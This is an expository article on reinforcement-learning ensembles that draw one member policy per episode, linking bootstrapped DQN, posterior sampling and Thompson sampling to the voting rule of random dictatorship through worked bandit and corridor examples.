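# Sampling one member policy per episode as random dictatorship

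## What an ensemble, an episode and a random dictatorship are

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Most such programs learn one rule of behaviour. Some learn several, pick one at random, and let it make every decision until the task ends and restarts. The best-known example is bootstrapped DQN, a 2016 system that learned to play Atari video games and used this random choice to explore. In voting theory, a rule called random dictatorship works the same way: one ballot, drawn at random, decides the election.

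Treating the sampling of one member policy per episode as a random dictatorship raises the questions of how often to hold the draw and how it benefits each competing policy. It also raises the more philosophical question of whether a system that switches its controlling policy at random still counts as one agent.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

Murphy (2025) sets out the standard vocabulary at length in *Reinforcement Learning*. A state, s, is the situation the agent is currently in, and an action, a, is one of the moves available in that state. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a reward, r, which is a number. An episode is one run of the task from a starting state to an end, such as one game of chess, after which the environment resets. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode. Researchers often shrink later rewards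 by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, but they can set γ to 1 when an episode has a fixed and known length.

A policy, π, gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state, including states the agent may never visit. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The greedy policy takes the available action with the largest Q in each state, so a value function also defines a policy. In practice, the program learns an estimate of Q from experience, and this estimate can be badly wrong about parts of the task the program has seldom seen.

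An ensemble is a set of K policies, or K value functions with their greedy policies, that one system keeps for the same task. Each is called a member, and Qₖ and πₖ are the value function and policy of member k. The members may be separate neural networks, but more often they are heads, which are separate output branches on one shared network. *Cross Learning in Deep Q-Networks* (2020) describes the heads of bootstrapped DQN as independent estimates of Q on top of common lower layers. The heads are not fully independent, because anything the lower layers fail to represent is missing for every head. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* that sharing layers saves computation but makes the heads less diverse.

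To say that a member "prefers" one policy to another means only that its value function gives the first a higher expected return.

### Thompson sampling with two slot machines

Thompson proposed the idea behind the lottery in 1933 for clinical trials, where a doctor has two treatments and does not know which works better. The usual modern illustration is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler chooses among several arms, each with its own fixed probability of paying out, which the gambler can learn only by pulling the arm.

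*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms, one of which has almost no chance of being the best. Of the other two, arm A has paid 600 times in 1,000 pulls and arm B has paid twice in five. A greedy gambler pulls A from now on. Further pulls will barely change A's estimated payout rate of 0.6, so the gambler never tries B again, even though five pulls are too few to estimate B's payout rate well.

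Thompson sampling handles this by acting on a random draw from the gambler's beliefs. If the gambler starts out taking every payout rate between 0 and 1 to be equally likely, Bayes' rule turns each arm's record into a beta distribution, a bell-like curve over possible rates whose two parameters are the successes plus one and the failures plus one. For A that is Beta(601, 401), a narrow spike around 0.6. For B it is Beta(3, 4), a broad hump with mean 3/7, or about 0.43. Before every pull, the gambler draws one rate for each arm from its curve and pulls the arm with the higher draw.

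How often does B win? Treat A's rate as exactly 0.6, which is nearly true. The chance that a draw from Beta(3, 4) exceeds 0.6 equals the chance of at most two heads in six tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time:

0.004 + 0.037 + 0.138 ≈ 0.18

So the gambler pulls B about 18% of the time and A about 82%, as Russo and colleagues report. (They print the parameters of B's curve as 4 and 6, which would make B's share about 10%, but the uniform starting belief and five pulls give 3 and 4.) These percentages are also the probabilities, given the record so far, that each arm is the better one. Thompson sampling means choosing each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far.

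If the next pull of B pays, B's chance of selection on the following round rises to about 0.29, and if it fails, the chance drops to about 0.10. The gambler draws a plausible payout rate for each machine, which Russo and colleagues warn against confusing with a plausible outcome of a single pull. Drawing imaginary wins and losses instead would produce a different and worse rule, because even a machine whose rate is known perfectly would keep generating lucky streaks.

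An ensemble can stand in for the curves. The gambler could draw a hundred pairs of plausible rates for A and B from their beliefs and write each pair on a card, which represents one member of the ensemble. About 82 of the cards would have a higher rate for A. If the gambler then shuffles the cards, draws one and pulls the arm with the higher rate on it, this approximates Thompson sampling, with precision limited by the number of cards.

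For tasks with many steps, Murphy describes the corresponding method as drawing one complete model of the environment at the start of an episode, following the best policy for that model until the episode ends, and then updating the beliefs. Drawing a Q function instead of a model avoids planning. Bootstrapped DQN is a simple way to do this, with each head serving as a Q function that can be drawn.

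### Ballots in a hat

Voting theory has a similar lottery. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) considers a community that must choose exactly one alternative from a finite list. Each voter ranks the whole list without ties. A decision scheme takes these rankings and returns a lottery, which assigns each alternative a probability, with the probabilities summing to one. Gibbard's first example is to put everyone's ballot in a hat, draw one at random, and adopt the alternative ranked first on it. He calls this scheme unattractive but includes it because no voter can gain by misreporting their ranking.

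This is the random dictatorship. An ordinary dictatorship always adopts the first choice of the same fixed voter. A random dictatorship draws the voter by lot. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, uses the name "uniform random dictatorship" for the version in which every voter has the same chance. Chances need not be equal. The general definition in *Probabilistic Fixed Ballot Rules and Hybrid Domains* (2021) gives voter k a fixed weight pₖ, zero or more, with all the weights summing to one. An alternative's probability of adoption is then the total weight of the voters who rank it first:

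P(x) = the sum of pₖ over all voters k whose first choice is x

If three voters out of five put x first and the draw is uniform, x wins with probability 0.6. Second and third choices have no influence, even when every voter has the same second choice. Setting one voter's weight to 1 and the others to 0 gives an ordinary dictatorship.

The hundred cards fit this definition exactly. The cards are the voters, the two arms are the alternatives, and the probability of pulling A is the share of cards that rank it first.

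For an ensemble on a task of many steps, the voters are the members and the alternatives are whole policies. Each member's ballot is the policy it prefers, which can be read directly from its value function. The winner's policy runs for one episode, and then there is another draw. The parallel works because the alternatives are whole policies, not single actions. A member that wins the draw has its complete plan carried out, including its responses to the states it encounters. If the alternatives were actions, each state would need its own election, and a member could win one and lose the next.

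Calling the procedure a dictatorship is an interpretation. Osband and colleagues present the draw as an approximation to Thompson sampling and do not describe the chosen head as a dictator. They do use the language of voting for a different policy, which takes the action with the most votes from the heads in each state. The electoral analogy is also loose in places. Gibbard's voters have fixed preferences and may lie about them, whereas the members of a learning ensemble have preferences that change as they train on new data, and they have no separate ballot in which to lie unless someone builds one. Facts about random dictatorship therefore apply to the members as they are at the moment of the draw, and claims about how the members change between draws need a separate argument.

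### The corridor

The rest of the discussion uses a small example. A corridor has seven cells in a row, numbered from −3 at the west end to 3 at the east end. Every episode starts in cell 0 and lasts three steps, and each step moves the agent one cell west or east. An episode is therefore just long enough for the agent to reach one end.

The ensemble has two members, West and East. West's value function assigns a reward of 1 to the west end, and East's assigns a reward of 1 to the east end. Neither assigns any reward elsewhere, and there is no discounting. At the start, in cell 0, West's Q is 1 for a step west and 0 for a step east, because a step east leaves the west end four cells away with two steps left. East's Q-values are the reverse. The draw selects each member with probability 1/2.

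A policy fixes a direction for each of the five cells between the ends, which makes 2⁵ = 32 policies. Four of them are equally good for West, because they all go west from cells 0, −1 and −2 and differ only in cells 1 and 2, which an agent under West's control never enters. Gibbard's ballots do not allow such ties, so the example breaks them by stipulating that West goes west in every cell and East goes east in every cell, even where the preferred end is already out of reach.

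The corridor's layout comes from Osband and colleagues, who use a chain of seven states in which the agent starts in the middle and has three steps. In their version, the agent knows that one end holds a small reward but doesn't know what the other end holds. They use it to show that an agent may have to follow a consistent plan for several steps before it learns anything. The corridor makes the two ends symmetrical, and each end has a member policy that favors it.

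### Disagreement about facts and about goals

The description of West and East leaves open what they disagree about, and there are two quite different possibilities.

The disagreement between West and East may be about a fact, the location of a single reward. West's estimate puts the reward in the west, and East's puts it in the east. At least one estimate is wrong, and visiting either end would help show which.

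The two members may instead disagree about goals. Both have a perfect map, but reaching the west end is a success only by West's standard, and reaching the east end only by East's. No number of visits to either end will make them agree, because neither has made an error.

The two cases have the same Q values, the same two policies and, given the same draw, the same path in any single episode. They differ in where the Q values come from. Russo and colleagues separate the two sources in their notation. A known function r converts outcomes into rewards and represents the agent's preferences, while the unknown parameters concern which outcomes an action brings. Members who disagree about facts share r but differ over the parameters, while members who disagree about goals have different versions of r. Representing a goal as a reward function relies on what Murphy calls the reward hypothesis, the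 claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. Murphy adds that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

Bootstrapped DQN belongs to the first kind because all its heads learn from the same game score. They differ because they start from different random settings and may train on different portions of the data. Gibbard's voters belong to the second kind, since his model includes their rankings but no fact about which alternative is correct. Arguments from voting theory may therefore fit an ensemble of rival goals better than they fit Bootstrapped DQN, which made the procedure well known. Justifications based on learning may fit only ensembles with a shared reward.

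### One draw or many

A system can run an ensemble by lottery in two ways. Under per-episode sampling, it draws member k with probability pₖ at the start of the episode, and that member's policy πₖ chooses every action in the episode. Under per-step mixing, it makes a new draw before each action with the same probabilities, and the drawn member chooses only that action.

The name "Thompson DQN" can be confusing. Osband and colleagues use it for their per-step variant, although they present per-episode sampling as the natural way to extend Thompson's idea to tasks of many steps. Thompson's original bandit rule draws a new sample before every pull, but in a bandit problem each pull is a whole episode, so per-step and per-episode sampling are the same. They differ in the corridor, where per-episode sampling tosses one fair coin to decide all three steps and per-step mixing tosses a separate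 coin for each step.

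## Drawing one member at the start of an episode

Per-episode sampling is older than the deep-learning systems that now use it. In *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, Strens (2000) proposed that a program form one hypothesis about its environment at the start of each trial and act on it until the trial ends. A similar earlier method resampled its hypotheses as often as possible. Strens argued that keeping the same hypothesis for many steps makes exploration consistent, and compared this to how people learn, by testing one idea through a coherent course of action before trying another.

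### Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning

Strens models the environment as a Markov decision process. This is a set of states and actions in which the current state and action alone fix the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The program does not know these probabilities. It starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over all the processes it considers possible, and it records which states and rewards have followed each action. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the updated distribution. Each episode then has four stages:

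1. Draw one complete process from the posterior.
2. Solve it, which means computing the best action in every state as if the drawn process were the true one.
3. Follow the resulting policy until the episode ends.
4. Add the new observations to the record and update the posterior.

Strens tried this on three small problems. One was a chain of five states in which the agent's action has the opposite of its intended effect a fifth of the time. Over the first 1,000 steps, his method collected a total reward of 3,158. Ordinary Q-learning with occasional random actions collected 1,594, and a program that planned with its single best estimate of the environment, but sometimes tried neglected actions, collected 2,855. In a maze with 264 states, his method collected 750 over the first 20,000 steps, against 1,508 for the planning program, and caught up only later. This is likely because most hypotheses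 about an unfamiliar maze are wrong, and his method acted on each one for up to 24 steps.

Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, call the method PSRL and prove a guarantee for it. The guarantee concerns regret, which for one episode is the expected return of the best policy minus the expected return of the policy the program followed, both measured in the true environment. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T steps in total, the expected sum of regret is at most of the order of

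H · S · √(A · T · log(SAT))

The bound grows with √T, so taking four times as many steps roughly doubles it, and the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) later tightened the bound to H√(SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors.

The 2013 theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the program is given them and the length of an episode, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The program must also be able to draw an environment from the posterior and solve it. The strongest assumption is that the true environment is drawn from the program's prior, and the bound is an average over that prior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that the method can therefore still learn slowly in particular environments. Later variants fix this by adding optimism, a rival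 approach to exploration in which the program gives poorly understood actions the highest values that are still plausible.

The proof uses the fact that, given everything the program has observed, the true environment and the drawn one have the same probability distribution. The best policy's return in the true environment therefore has the same expected value as the drawn policy's return in the drawn environment. So expected regret equals the expected gap between the return the drawn policy would earn in the drawn environment and the return it earns in the true one. The program follows the drawn policy, so it encounters this gap directly, and its observations correct the posterior in the places it visited.

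Suppose that a single reward of 1 lies at one end of the corridor and that the prior gives each end probability 1/2. Every model the program might draw predicts a return of 1. The policy earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so expected regret in the first episode is 1/2. That episode reveals where the reward is, so every later draw is correct and total expected regret stays at 1/2 however many episodes follow.

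Several workers can run the procedure in parallel, each drawing its own model. Chen, Dong and colleagues prove in *Society of Agents* that when n workers pool their data, the regret bound per worker falls in proportion to 1/√n.

PSRL is Thompson sampling applied to whole policies. It can be read as a random dictatorship with one voter for every possible environment. Each voter's ballot is the best policy for its environment, and its weight is the posterior probability of that environment. Learning changes the weights but not the ballots. In the corridor, if the agent goes to the west end and finds nothing, all the weight moves to the voter for the east.

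### Bootstrapped DQN, line by line

The first two stages are impractical for a large task. In an Atari game, they would require maintaining a posterior over every process that could generate the screens, then solving one of those processes exactly. Bootstrapped DQN avoids both stages by drawing a Q function instead.

The system builds on DQN, or deep Q-network, a neural network that takes the last few screen images and outputs a Q estimate for every available action. DQN stores each step it takes in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from this store. For each stored step, from state s to state s′ with reward r, it moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards a target:

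y = r + γ · max Q⁻(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Q⁻ is the target network, an older copy of the network that the program replaces only every 10,000 steps, so that the estimates do not chase a target that moves with every update. (The Atari experiments use a refinement in which the current network picks a′ and the older copy supplies its value.)

Osband and colleagues change this as follows:

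1. Build a network with K heads, each with its own random starting weights, and one empty replay buffer for all of them.
2. At the start of each episode, draw a head k, with probability 1/K for each.
3. At every step until the episode ends, take the action with the largest Qₖ(s, a).
4. After every step, draw a mask, which is a list of K numbers m₁ to m_K, usually zeros and ones. Store the step in the buffer together with its mask.
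5. At regular intervals, take a batch from the buffer and move each head j towards its own target, r + γ · max Qⱼ⁻(s′, a′), after multiplying the correction by mⱼ.

One head chooses the actions, but every head whose mask entry is 1 is trained on the resulting data, regardless of which head was in control.

The separate targets in the last line keep the heads' disagreement from fading and let a high estimate spread to earlier steps. Suppose that in the corridor the agent has not yet taken the step from cell 2 to cell 3. East's estimate for that step is 1 and West's is 0. The buffer contains a step from cell 1 to cell 2, with no reward. When each head trains on its own target, East's value for this earlier step moves towards 1 and West's moves towards 0. East's high estimate then spreads back one cell at a time until it reaches cell 0, where it can send the agent east from the start. If both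 heads trained on the average of their two estimates, both values would move towards 1/2, and the disagreement would fade as training went on.

Osband and colleagues make a related point with a longer chain, where the correct policy is to go right at every step. The ensemble can learn this policy if, at the edge of the explored region, some head happens to assign a higher value to the untried action than to the familiar one. That head's own target network then propagates the difference in value back to the start of the chain. No head has to begin with the correct policy, which would be exponentially unlikely in a long chain.

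### What keeps the members different

The masks make the method a bootstrap. In statistics, the bootstrap estimates how uncertain a result is by recomputing it on many resampled copies of the data, in which some observations appear more than once and others are missing. The masks approximate this resampling while the data are still arriving. If each mask entry is 1 with probability p, each head trains on its own random selection of about a fraction p of the experience.

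For the main Atari experiments, Osband and colleagues set p to 1, so all heads trained on all the data. They describe this as an ensemble with no bootstrapping. A head that ignores half of each batch needs about twice as many batches to learn the same amount. When they varied p on the game Breakout, every value gave similar results and beat DQN, so they chose the one that needed the least computation.

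Osband and colleagues call this result strange, since bootstrapping had been essential in their own test, where they fitted curves to a small set of noisy points. They offer several explanations for why the heads stay different anyway. The heads start from different random weights, so they generalise differently to unfamiliar situations, and their separate targets can enlarge small initial differences. Atari games are also deterministic, so the stored steps contain no noise for resampling to reveal. Finally, DQN learns so slowly that even at p = 0.5 the heads would probably see much the same data. They did not test these explanations separately, and say more research is needed.

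Random starting weights serve here as a makeshift prior. *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration* (Osband and Van Roy, 2015) had already shown what can happen without one, using an example with two slot machines. The first always pays 0.01. The second pays 1 with probability 0.02 and otherwise nothing, so its average payout of 0.02 is twice as high. The program tries each machine once. With probability 0.98, it gets 0.01 from the first and 0 from the second, and from then on every resampled data set contains only those values. Every member estimates a higher average for the first machine, so the program never returns to the second, whichever member it draws.

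They fix this by adding artificial data. In their simulations, they gave each machine one artificial observation, drawn at random between 0 and 1, before resampling. Some resamples then favoured the second machine, so the program tried it again and learned. They also show that, for a slot machine that pays either 0 or 1, a version of the bootstrap with suitable artificial data is exactly equivalent to Thompson sampling.

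Random starting weights are a weaker safeguard, because training can overwrite them, and Osband and colleagues warn that they will not be enough in every situation. In 2018 Osband and his co-workers introduced randomised prior functions, which *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) describes as adding to each trainable head a second network with fixed random weights. Head k's estimate is then a sum:

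Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + bₖ(s, a)

Training adjusts fₖ but leaves bₖ fixed. Suppose bₖ contributes 0.7 for a step whose true value is 0. Once the buffer contains that step, training pushes fₖ towards −0.7 and the sum towards 0. If the buffer contains nothing similar, little cancels bₖ. Each head has a different bₖ, so the heads continue to disagree about what the agent has not tried.

*Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) tests the two sources of variety separately on a simple four-action bandit problem in which some observations are noisier than others. The comparison assumes an infinitely large ensemble, which removes error from having too few members. Plain ensembles did far worse than ensembles with prior functions, and ensembles with both prior functions and bootstrapping did best. That bootstrapping helped on a noisy problem fits the suggestion that it was unnecessary on Atari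 because Atari lacks noise.

Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026) still use bootstrapping to train an ensemble of policies directly, without first learning a separate reward model. They can do this because a policy trained with a penalty for straying from a reference policy implicitly encodes a reward function, so an ensemble of such policies can represent uncertainty about rewards.

### The Atari results of 2016

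Osband and colleagues trained bootstrapped DQN with ten heads on 49 Atari games, for 200 million frames per game. They compared it with their own implementation of DQN, which explored by sometimes choosing a random action. They report that bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores 30% faster on average.

The paper claims that bootstrapped DQN improves the final score on most games, but in its table of best evaluation scores, bootstrapped DQN is ahead of the paper's own DQN on 24 games, behind on 24 and level on one. It scored 855 to DQN's 437 in Breakout, but 9,083 to DQN's 19,184 in Seaquest. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards, it found the first key after 20 million frames, while DQN had found no reward after 200 million. But it failed to learn from this success, and its best evaluation score was 100, compared with a human score of 4,753.

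The paper also reports a measure of how much reward a program collects while learning, over the first 20 million frames. On the 14 games that an earlier team had used, bootstrapped DQN averaged 0.62 and DQN 0.29. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the 0.29 comes from the earlier team's DQN, and the 0.62 comes from a variant of bootstrapped DQN in which all ten heads send their full corrections into the shared layers, which in effect raises the learning rate there. Osband and colleagues' own DQN scored 0.35, and the standard bootstrapped DQN, which divides the corrections by ten, scored 0.41. Most of the improvement from 0.35 to 0.62 therefore appeared only when the scaling was removed, and it may be due as much to faster training as to better exploration.

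The Atari runs also depart from a pure random dictatorship in two ways. During training, the program still replaced some of the drawn head's choices with random actions, at a rate that fell from 100% to 1% over the first million steps. In the evaluations, the ten heads voted on every action, so the scores in the table of best scores come from a majority vote among heads that had learned under a lottery. Osband and colleagues say that each head had learned a distinct, high-scoring policy, although later work found individual members to be weak. Their clearest evidence for the lottery itself comes from artificial chain problems, where drawing a new head at every step removed the advantage.

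### Who holds the votes

Learning in PSRL shifts weight between voters whose ballots are fixed, whereas learning in an ensemble changes the ballots and leaves every member's weight at 1/K. If the data refute East's estimate, East is still drawn with probability 1/K, but training revises its values until it also goes west.

This can only approximate Thompson sampling, because an ensemble of K members can only assign probabilities in multiples of 1/K. Slot machine B from the earlier example should receive about 18% of the pulls, but ten cards drawn from the gambler's beliefs might give it 10%, 20% or 30%. With probability 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%, none of the ten would favour B. A policy with a 1% chance of being the best is favoured by no member in about 90% of ten-member ensembles. Exact Thompson sampling draws afresh each episode, so an unlucky draw affects only that episode, whereas an ensemble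 keeps its members, so a policy that none of them favours stays that way until training happens to change one of them.

Lu and Van Roy (2017), in *Ensemble Sampling*, tried to establish how many members are enough. Their algorithm draws M models from the prior. In each round it picks one at random, takes the action that model rates highest, and then updates all M models, adding different random noise to the observed reward for each. If the actions were fixed in advance, the models would remain independent draws from the exact posterior. But the models choose the actions, so chance variation in the early ensemble affects which data arrive and, through the data, every member.

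Their theorem concerns linear bandits, in which a list of d features describes each action and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights. For N actions and T rounds, it requires

M ≥ (4N/ε²) · log(4NT/ε³)

to keep the average loss per round within ε of Thompson sampling's, where ε is a fraction of the difference between the best and the worst action. The attraction of the formula is that M grows only with the logarithm of T. The numbers themselves are large. Two actions, 1,000 rounds and ε = 0.1 call for about 12,700 models, many more than the 1,000 that Thompson sampling would draw over the same period.

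The proof was also wrong. Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári report in *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* that Qin and co-workers found a flaw in 2022, which Lu and Van Roy confirmed in a revised manuscript. Qin's group could prove a good bound only for ensembles whose size grows in proportion to T, which defeats the purpose of keeping an ensemble.

In 2024 Janz and colleagues proved that order d log T members are enough for a slightly modified algorithm that uses each random perturbation with either a plus or a minus sign. Their argument requires that in every round the ensemble has a reasonable chance of drawing a member that overestimates the value of the best available action, since following an optimistic member either yields the reward it predicts or produces data that correct it. The ensemble doesn't have to match the posterior closely. If one of the 2m signed perturbations gives such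 a member and all have equal weight, the chance of drawing it is 1/(2m). Their regret bound grows with d to the power 5/2, compared with 3/2 for the usual bound on Thompson sampling. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026) removes this difference while keeping the ensemble at order d log T. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) reaches the same order of ensemble size with members that share an incrementally updated matrix.

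These results answer the question of growth, but they give little evidence on whether ten heads are enough for Atari. They concern bandits, where an episode is a single step, and linear rewards, where the program can compute the best fit to the data exactly. The constants are also large. With ten features, 10,000 rounds and a permitted failure probability of 1%, Janz and colleagues' condition requires about 40,000 members at the settings they suggest. Constants in such proofs are usually far from tight, so this is not evidence against small ensembles, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they work. The case for ten heads is empirical. On Breakout, Osband and colleagues found that more heads learned faster and that a small number gave most of the benefit.

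All of this work treats the members as equals. In *Bayesian Ensemble for Sequential Decision-Making*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead treat the choice of a member as a bandit problem, with the members as the arms. They use the rewards that follow each choice to update the probability of drawing each member. They apply this method to bandits and to a deep Q-network, and report good results in both synthetic and real-world settings.

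Liu and colleagues replace a uniform random dictatorship with a weighted one, where the weights depend on how well things went when each member was in control. Evidence can then change a member's chance of being drawn as well as its policy. PSRL also let evidence shift the chances of being drawn, but equally weighted heads do not. The weights are still not the probabilities that each policy is optimal, because a member's past rewards are evidence about the policy it had at the time, and training may have changed that policy since. The method also needs a reward that all members share. Results can show whether to trust West or East about the location of a reward, but if the two have different goals, any single score used to adjust their weights would have to favour one goal or set a trade-off between them.

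## How often to draw again

Under per-episode sampling in the corridor, a single fair coin flip determines whether the agent goes West or East, and the agent walks three steps that way to the end. It reaches each member's preferred end half the time, so each member's expected return, by its own value function, is 1/2.

Per-step mixing tosses the coin three times. The eight possible sequences of tosses are equally likely, and only two of them, three Wests and three Easts, take the agent to an end. The chance of reaching an end is therefore

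2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4

and each member's expected return falls to 1/8. In the other six sequences the agent finishes in cell −1 or cell 1, where neither member assigns any reward.

The difference grows quickly with distance. If the ends are N steps away and the episode lasts N steps, per-episode sampling still reaches an end every time, while per-step mixing does so with probability 2 × (1/2)^N. At N = 10, that is 1 in 512.

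Unequal weights make this much worse for the member with less weight. Suppose West has weight 0.9 and East 0.1. Per-episode sampling gives them expected returns of 0.9 and 0.1. Per-step mixing gives West 0.9³, or about 0.73, and East 0.1³, or 0.001. This cuts West's expected return by about a fifth and East's by 99%. In general, a member with weight p has an expected return of p under per-episode sampling and p^N under per-step mixing.

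### Plans that assume their own completion

The problem arises because a policy's Q-values measure expected return when that same policy chooses every later action. West's Q for a first step west is 1 only if West's policy also takes the next two steps. Under per-step mixing, two more tosses have to come up West, so the step is worth 1/4. West's map of the corridor is correct, and the error comes only from assuming that West will choose the later actions.

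In the path west, east, west, each step was the greedy choice of the member in control at that moment. But neither value function assigns any value to the path as a whole, which ends in cell −1.

The usual training rule doesn't correct the mistake, because in bootstrapped DQN head k's target uses the largest Qₖ in the next state, regardless of which head will choose the action there. Correct values might not help either, because West would still prefer a step worth 1/4 to one worth 0. They would matter if, for example, the agent could stop in cell 0 for a guaranteed reward of 0.3. West's inflated estimate of 1 would lead it to pass up that reward, even though continuing is worth only 1/4.

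The figure of 1/4 depends on how the members break ties. After a first step east, West can no longer reach its end, so its value function rates both directions at 0. In the example, West is assumed to go west anyway, which stops East from reaching its end and gains West nothing. If members broke such ties at random, the agent would continue in its first direction with probability 3/4 at each remaining step, and would reach an end with probability (3/4)² = 9/16. If the program skipped any member that rated both directions equally, the first toss would settle the direction for the whole episode, and the agent would always reach an end. However, learned estimates almost never tie exactly, so a real program would have trouble recognising a member with nothing left to gain.

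The ties disappear if the episode instead runs until the agent reaches an end and both members lose 0.1 per step. Each member then strictly prefers its own direction in every cell. Even in cell 2, West's value function gives 0.5 for walking five steps to the west end and −0.1 for stepping onto the east end. With per-episode sampling, the agent reaches an end in three steps, so each member expects 1/2 − 0.3 = 0.2. With per-step mixing, the agent follows a random walk that takes 3² = 9 steps on average to reach an end, so each member expects 1/2 − 0.9 = −0.4.

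If East chose every action in every episode, West would get −0.3. Both members therefore do worse under per-step mixing than they would if their rival always had control. In this strong sense, per-step mixing produces behaviour that no member would choose. This happens because the probabilities are the same in every cell. The next section explains how a step-by-step policy can avoid it by varying the probabilities from cell to cell.

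### Deep exploration

When members disagree about facts, breaking off a plan also loses information. Osband and colleagues call exploration that follows a consistent direction over many steps deep exploration. It may require actions that bring no immediate reward or information. In their version of the corridor, the agent learns nothing from its first two steps towards the unknown end, so an agent that looks only for information in the next step has no reason to take them.

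When a single reward is equally likely to be at either end, PSRL finds it in one episode, as the earlier example showed. If the ends are N steps away, a program that draws a new model at every step turns back and forth until it gets N matching draws. With ties broken as before, this takes 2^(N−1) episodes on average, which is 4 at N = 3, 512 at N = 10 and 524,288 at N = 20. The failed episodes don't improve its chances, because visiting the middle cells gives no information about the ends and the posterior stays at 1/2.

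To test this with neural networks, Osband and colleagues built chains of N states. The agent starts near the left end, each episode lasts N + 9 steps, and going right at every step earns the highest possible total reward, 10. They compared bootstrapped DQN with Thompson DQN, the per-step variant, which is otherwise identical. Each program had 2,000 episodes on each length of chain, with three random seeds. They counted a program as successful once it had completed 100 episodes with the optimal reward.

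They plotted the median learning times against 99 + 2^(N−11), a conservative lower bound on the expected learning time of any program that explores without a multi-step plan. The bound is 100 episodes at N = 11, 611 at N = 20 and 2,147 at N = 22, which is more episodes than the experiment ran. Only bootstrapped DQN performed well on long chains. Thompson DQN failed, as did a program that took a majority vote among the heads at every step and one that followed a single value estimate with occasional random actions.

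Bootstrapped DQN and Thompson DQN differ only in when they draw a head, so comparing them isolates the effect of timing. The test is small, though, and uses what Osband and colleagues call toy problems, which they designed to require deep exploration. When they described the states to the network in a different way, bootstrapped DQN, which holds one head for the whole episode, failed to learn the best policy within 2,000 episodes in two of ten runs.

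Another experiment used a chain in which a step right succeeds only half the time and otherwise moves the agent left. Averaged across ten seeds, bootstrapped DQN did about as well as PSRL over the first 2,000 episodes, even though only PSRL had the exact list of states. A member that controls an episode follows a policy rather than a fixed list of actions, so when chance pushes the agent back, the member has an action for the new state that still belongs to the same plan.

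It is less clear how much this matters on ordinary tasks. Osband and colleagues note that in many Atari games small rewards always mark part of the best policy, which may be why occasional random actions work so well there. When rewards arrive every few steps, plans can be short, so redrawing disrupts them less. Their Atari results don't settle the question, because the comparison described earlier is with ordinary DQN, not Thompson DQN.

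A newer study uses Deep Sea, a grid version of the chain. A diver starts at the top left of a grid with d rows and sinks one row per step, moving left or right each time. Treasure worth 1 lies at the bottom right, and only a diver who moves right at every step reaches it. Each move right brings a small penalty and each move left a small reward, so early experience favors moving left. With ten rows, a diver who chose each move by a fair coin toss would find the treasure on average once in 2⁹ = 512 episodes.

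Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, tested their method on this task against PSRL and bootstrapped DQN. Their method keeps a set of sampled Q functions that approximates the posterior more carefully than separately trained heads, and follows one of them for each episode. On the ten-row grid it settled on the best policy after roughly 200 episodes, while the regret of bootstrapped DQN with the same number of members kept rising. The regret curves average only three runs. Across larger grids, with five seeds each, learning time grew in proportion to d^6.8 for PSRL and d^3.4 for their method, so doubling the depth d multiplied learning time by about 110 for PSRL and 11 for their method.

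None of the programs in this comparison redrew at every step, so the comparison offers no direct evidence about redrawing that often. It does show that an ensemble can still fail when one member keeps control for the whole episode, if its members are bad at choosing where to go.

### When redrawing does no harm

Per-step and per-episode sampling give the same results in one-step problems, such as slot machines, and wherever all the members choose the same action, because it then doesn't matter which member the program draws.

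Osband and colleagues watched videos of trained heads playing several Atari games and found that all heads agreed at clearly crucial decision points and differed at less important ones. If that is typical, mixing trained heads step by step would do little damage. But the observation is informal and applies only to heads after training. While a program is still exploring, the heads disagree exactly where a consistent plan would be useful.

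Redrawing is also harmless when the choices in an episode are independent of one another. Suppose an episode consists of three unrelated choices, each giving 1/3 to whichever member gets its way. Both procedures give each member an expected return of 1/2. Per-episode sampling gives one member everything and the other nothing, whereas under per-step mixing a given member gets nothing only one time in eight. This more even spread is a reason to redraw when choices are independent. In the corridor, however, the value of each step depends on the steps that follow.

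### Evidence that arrives during an episode

The drawback of holding is that the drawn member stays in control even after the evidence favors another member. Suppose an episode in the corridor lasts five steps, with a single reward at one end and a sign in each of cells −1 and 1 showing where the reward is. If the reward is in the east and the program draws West, the agent reads the sign after one step west. It then has four steps left and the east end is four cells away, so it has just enough time to get there.

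If the first draw wrongly sends the program west, per-episode sampling keeps it going west and it earns nothing. A program that redraws from the updated posterior turns round and earns 1. Since the first draw is wrong half the time, the expected return in the first episode is 1/2 if the program keeps its first draw and 1 if it redraws, even at every step. Once the program has seen from the sign which direction is right, every later draw gives that direction, so it no longer switches back and forth.

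In this example, holding loses an expected 1/2 only once, because the next episode's draw takes account of the sign. Redrawing without such a sign can waste a number of episodes that grows exponentially with distance. But holding loses more in longer episodes, since a bad draw can waste the rest of the episode, as probably happened in Strens's maze.

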